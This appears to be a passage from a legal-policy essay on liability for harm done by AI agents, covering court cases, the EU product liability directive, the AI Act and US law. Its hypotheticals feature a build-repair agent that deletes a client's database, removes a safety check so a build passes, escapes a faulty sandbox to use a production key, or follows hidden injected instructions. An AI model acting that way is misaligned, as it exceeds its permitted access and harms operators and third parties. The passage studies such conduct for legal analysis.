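The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI system concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. He bought two flights for C$1,630.36, but the airline refused him a refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

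In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

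The ruling would help someone the build-repair agent misled. Suppose the agent tells a customer on the issue tracker that a folder is safe to delete, and the customer loses a week's work. The firm couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent wrote the reply, because in all three deployments the agent would be speaking for the firm, as Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline.

The Moffatt decision is much less help to the client with the deleted database. The tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and its decision concerned statements he had relied on, whereas nobody relied on anything the build-repair agent told them. The chatbot's supplier wasn't a party, so the tribunal did not have to divide the loss between a provider and an operator. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, and a company that did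 might have done better.

As Business Law Today points out, the tribunal handles small claims and is not a court, so judges don't have to follow its ruling. Air Canada sent an employee rather than a lawyer and gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. A commentary published on Barry Sookman's website, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling could be right even if both descriptions are accurate. But the tribunal rejected a weak argument, and a better-prepared defendant would probably argue about care and causation instead.

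### Cases closer to agents

No published judgment appears to settle who pays when an AI agent destroys a third party's data, though several cases deal with parts of the problem.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a currency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell cryptocurrency to other programs at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that this broke its contract. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges examined what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, since the program always gave the same output for the same input. That method works badly for a language model. For example, the developer who configured the build-repair agent did not write its commands and could not have predicted most of them.

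In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California in 2024 allowed a job applicant to continue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplies software that screens applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' legal agent because they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. The ruling shows that a supplier can't always avoid responsibility by arguing that the customer made the final choice. It doesn't make providers liable for every task that customers delegate, because it came early in the case and applied anti-discrimination statutes.

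In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose shopping agent logs in to Amazon with the user's account. Amazon alleged that the agent accessed its site without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. The dispute matters for any agent that uses its user's logins, as in deployment C, because the user's consent may not be enough if the website's owner objects.

### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

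People in the European Union can also claim under product liability law, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old rules, from 1985, covered software sold without a physical object. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles this by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It also treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The harness, the model and the sandbox software could therefore all qualify as products in A, B and C. The rules still don't cover services as such, but a digital service that a product needs in order to work counts as one of its components if the product's manufacturer controls the connection.

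A manufacturer could once escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands. Under the new rules, it generally can't do so if the defect comes from software still under its control, which includes software it can update. This fits deployment A well, since the provider can change the harness and the sandbox at any time. The rule also covers a harness on the developer's laptop if its vendor publishes updates. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update, but not for a user's failure to install one it supplied.

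A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. It isn't yet clear how much safety the public may expect from an agent, but the directive's introduction rules out some excuses. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If an attacker exploits a security flaw in a defective product, the attacker's part doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A provider could still argue that no model resists every hidden instruction, so the public can't reasonably expect one to. The outcome would probably depend on whether the provider had limited what a manipulated model could do.

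### Who can claim, and for what data

Only natural persons, meaning people rather than companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but not for data used for professional purposes. According to the directive's introduction, this exclusion applies even if the use is only partly professional. The client in the $400,000 example is a company that lost business data, so it cannot claim under the directive, whichever deployment the firm chose.

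The directive could still affect the firm, because the firm makes software. Suppose it sells a photo storage app to consumers in the EU. The agent repairs a build by removing a safety check, a developer approves the change, and the released app deletes a customer's family photos. The customer can claim from the firm, as the app's manufacturer, the cost of recovering them, without showing that anyone was careless. A wedding photographer who loses her clients' pictures in the same accident has no claim under the directive. If the firm restores the photos from a backup for free, the customer has probably suffered no financial loss. Data protection law would cover theft of the photos.

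The firm can't exclude this liability in its terms of sale, and national law can't cap it. If several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the whole amount from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards. A provider that has paid an injured person might then try to recover the money from the firm under an indemnity in the provider's own terms, because the ban on exclusions protects only the injured person.

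If a 40-person firm supplies its software as a component of a bigger company's product, the two may agree to waive recourse, so that the bigger company can't recover from the firm what it has to pay to injured people. This exception applies only if the firm is a small enterprise under EU rules, with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The agreement doesn't stop an injured person from suing the firm directly.

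### How a claimant proves a defect

Somebody who lost her photos has no access to the firm's code or the agent's logs. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and even to compile new documents. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the damage, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

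The defendant can rebut these presumptions, but it needs records to do so. A firm that deleted its session logs after a month could be unable to answer a claim made two years later. Claimants have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer. Their right generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that appear slowly.

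Germany's disclosure rules go further than the directive's. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order disclosure from companies that are not being sued, including software and service providers. In a claim over the photo app, a court might order the agent's provider to disclose the session records. The provider could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal wouldn't create a presumption that the app was defective.

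### The exemption for open source

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Publishing code on an open repository is not in itself commercial, and neither, normally, is supplying software as a non-profit organisation. OpenClaw's volunteers are therefore probably exempt. A project loses the exemption if it charges for the software, or if it supplies the software in exchange for personal data that it uses for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

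The directive also covers products that companies give away in the course of business, so free software is not automatically exempt. A vendor that lets developers download a harness for free and then charges them for the model would have difficulty claiming the exemption. When a company builds a non-commercial component into its own commercial product, the company, not the component's developers, is liable for defects in that component. A business that sells a hosted version of OpenClaw could be in this position, depending on how much of the product is its own. heise online's *Software providers beware* notes that the exact scope of the exemption is still under discussion.

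### Which products and which countries

The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December", but in May the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December, so the rules start a day earlier. Older products stay under the old rules, and the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

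The starting date is hard to apply to software that changes every week. Claude Managed Agents and OpenClaw were both available before December, so a provider could argue that its agent predates the starting date, even if the harm happens in 2028. The injured person could reply that a later update substantially modified the agent, and the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied on the day of the change. A bug fix would presumably not count as a substantial modification, but a new model that can do far more and creates new hazards might.

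Each member state must also write the rules into its own law, and many were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken only first steps and five with no visible progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government had said it would meet the deadline. The same day, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a blog for small businesses, that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

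These delays affect claims, because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim against the state for its delay. The national laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use milder wording for how hard a defect must be to prove before a court presumes it, and that judges may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

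Britain is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

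The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply AI systems and for those that use them, which it calls deployers. Authorities can fine a company that breaks these duties, but an injured person doesn't receive the fine. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications or assessing credit. A deployer of such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, have competent people oversee it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

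An agent that repairs builds is not on the Act's high-risk list in its ordinary use, so the 2026 changes to the Act's timetable matter little to this firm. They would matter if the firm used the same agent to screen applicants. The duties for suppliers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model, began to apply in August 2025.

A supplier's breach of the AI Act might make a product liability claim easier to win, even though the Act itself creates no such claim. The court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that happened, or if it lacks legally required logging.

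In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

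The withdrawal mostly hurts claimants like the firm's client. The proposal covered companies as well as people and was not limited to private data. Without it, a business that loses its database has to prove fault and causation under its own country's ordinary law. But the proposal would have helped such a business less than it seems, because the disclosure rule would not have applied to a build-repair agent, and for systems outside the high-risk group, courts would have presumed causation only where it was excessively difficult to prove.

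### The United States

In the United States, liability is mostly a matter for the states. California has passed a short rule on AI, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025. It prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and says it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* records that trade unions supported an earlier version of the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

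The new rule bars one defence but doesn't make anybody automatically liable. In all three deployments, the client would still have to prove its case, and California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability. It also lets them present evidence about the fault of any other person or company, so the firm could say that the provider's sandbox failed, and the provider could say that the firm gave the agent a production login. The section makes no exception for open-source developers, so OpenClaw's maintainers couldn't use the barred defence either, but they could still use all the others.

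California's SB 813, which has since been signed, began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI systems under state supervision. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. A provider can rely on that defence only if it is in the final text. The provider's certificate may not protect the operator too, since it gives little information about which logins a particular customer gave its agent.

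Other rules cover contracts that programs make. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Such a program can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about it at the time. If the build-repair agent orders $5,000 of cloud capacity through a tool the firm gave it, the firm will probably have to pay. Federal law requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it binds, so the firm could dispute the order if an outsider's hidden instruction caused it. The model law's official comments describe future programs that would act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the law to them.

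American product liability law is less certain to cover an agent. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that the app could count as a product for claims about its design. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Even where software is a product, the law mainly covers personal injury and property damage. A company that lost only data would face the same dispute as in a negligence claim.

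Official investigations, such as the Australian parliament's inquiry after the Medicare breach, can help private claimants by uncovering documents they would struggle to obtain themselves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, for instance by advertising isolation that a product lacks. Such proceedings usually end in orders or penalties, and the owner of a deleted database still has to bring its own claim.

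### Should the operator pay?

Legal scholars disagree about who should bear losses like these. Some look first to the people who put the system to work. Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), compares an AI system to an employee and argues that the people behind it should be strictly liable for the harm it causes, as employers are for harm caused by their employees. For the build-repair agent, this points to the firm, which chose the task, benefits from it and decides which logins the agent gets. No provider could have known that a token in an unrelated file at PocketOS gave access to the company's whole hosting account.

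But an operator in deployment A can't inspect or repair the provider's sandbox, so making it pay for a failure there wouldn't make the sandbox safer. A small firm may also be unable to pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that someone who can't pay for all of a possible loss has too little reason to prevent it. If a $100,000 loss would bankrupt the firm, a $400,000 loss costs it no more, and the client bears the rest. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, but it works only if insurers will cover agents.

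### Should the provider pay?

Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) supplies the main argument for holding providers liable. He proposed that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply, because that person will compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the harm. A provider can protect all its customers with one fix, and it sees far more failures than any single customer does.

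The argument is weaker when the operator's own choices cause the loss. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, each with one agent, and must pay for everything the agents destroy. By the earlier estimates, an agent limited to staging has an expected loss of $100 a year, and one with production access has $8,000. If 900 careful customers limit their agents to staging and 100 careless ones allow production access, the expected total is 900 × $100 + 100 × $8,000, or $890,000 a year. Spread evenly, that adds $890 to each customer's annual bill. The careful customers pay almost nine times their own expected losses, while the careless ones pay $7,110 less than theirs and so have less reason to restrict their agents.

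Providers could respond much as insurers do, by charging more for riskier access or by refusing production logins unless the customer has a tested backup. But to set such prices, a provider would have to inspect its customers' systems, and many customers self-host to avoid that. It also couldn't check an agent in deployment C, where it sees only the requests to its model.

### Should both be strictly liable?

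*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by experts who advised the European Commission, tries to combine the two approaches. It distinguishes a "frontend operator", who decides to use a system and benefits from it, from a "backend operator", who keeps defining its features and supporting it. For technology that can cause serious harm in public places, it recommends strict liability for whichever of the two has more control over the risk. The test also suits a build-repair agent, though the experts did not have one in mind. In A, the provider controls the sandbox and the firm controls the access. In C, the developer has nearly all the control.

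Liability is difficult to assign because control is divided even within one accident. If the agent in deployment A escapes a faulty sandbox and then uses a production key that the firm left within reach, the sandbox's provider and the firm both contributed. Making each liable for the full amount, as the EU does with manufacturers, spares the victim from working out their shares. The richer of the two will then usually pay first and dispute how to divide the cost afterwards.

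Shavell set out another advantage of strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider running the activity less often. A firm that had to pay for them might let the agent repair builds only on weekdays, when somebody is watching. Weil addresses far greater harm than a deleted database in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would apply strict liability to advanced AI systems and add punitive damages in cases that came close to a disaster too large for anyone to compensate.

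Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) argues that strict liability could discourage people from using a machine that is safer than the person it replaces, because they would pay for accidents that a careful human could have caused without being liable. He would judge such a machine by the ordinary standard of negligence. This argument applies to the build-repair agent only if it makes fewer harmful mistakes than a developer repairing a build at midnight, and there are no published figures comparing the two.

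### What this would mean for open-source maintainers

All three approaches become harder to defend when nobody sells the software. A maintainer who publishes a harness for free can't raise the price to cover claims, and doesn't know who uses it or for what. Under strict liability, many would stop publishing, and others might abandon their projects, leaving nobody to patch them. The United States' 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy therefore favoured placing responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, rather than on the open-source developer of a component that a company builds into its product. The EU's exemption follows much the same reasoning.

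The exemption can leave people who are harmed without compensation. If a flaw in OpenClaw's own code lets an agent delete a neighbour's family photos, the neighbour has no product liability claim against the maintainers and must prove that the operator was careless. An operator who installed every update and kept the sandbox on may not have been careless, in which case the neighbour bears the loss. A customer of a commercial harness with the same flaw could have obtained compensation. Given OpenClaw's record of advisories, this is a realistic possibility.

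A fund paid for by companies that earn money from agents could compensate such people without making volunteers liable. The directive already lets member states set up schemes for victims who can't recover compensation from anyone, preferably without public money. Germany's parliament has asked its government to examine a privately financed fund for product liability claims, according to A&O Shearman, but the request isn't binding. Until such a fund exists, anyone who self-hosts an open-source agent should assume that no manufacturer will share the cost of any harm.
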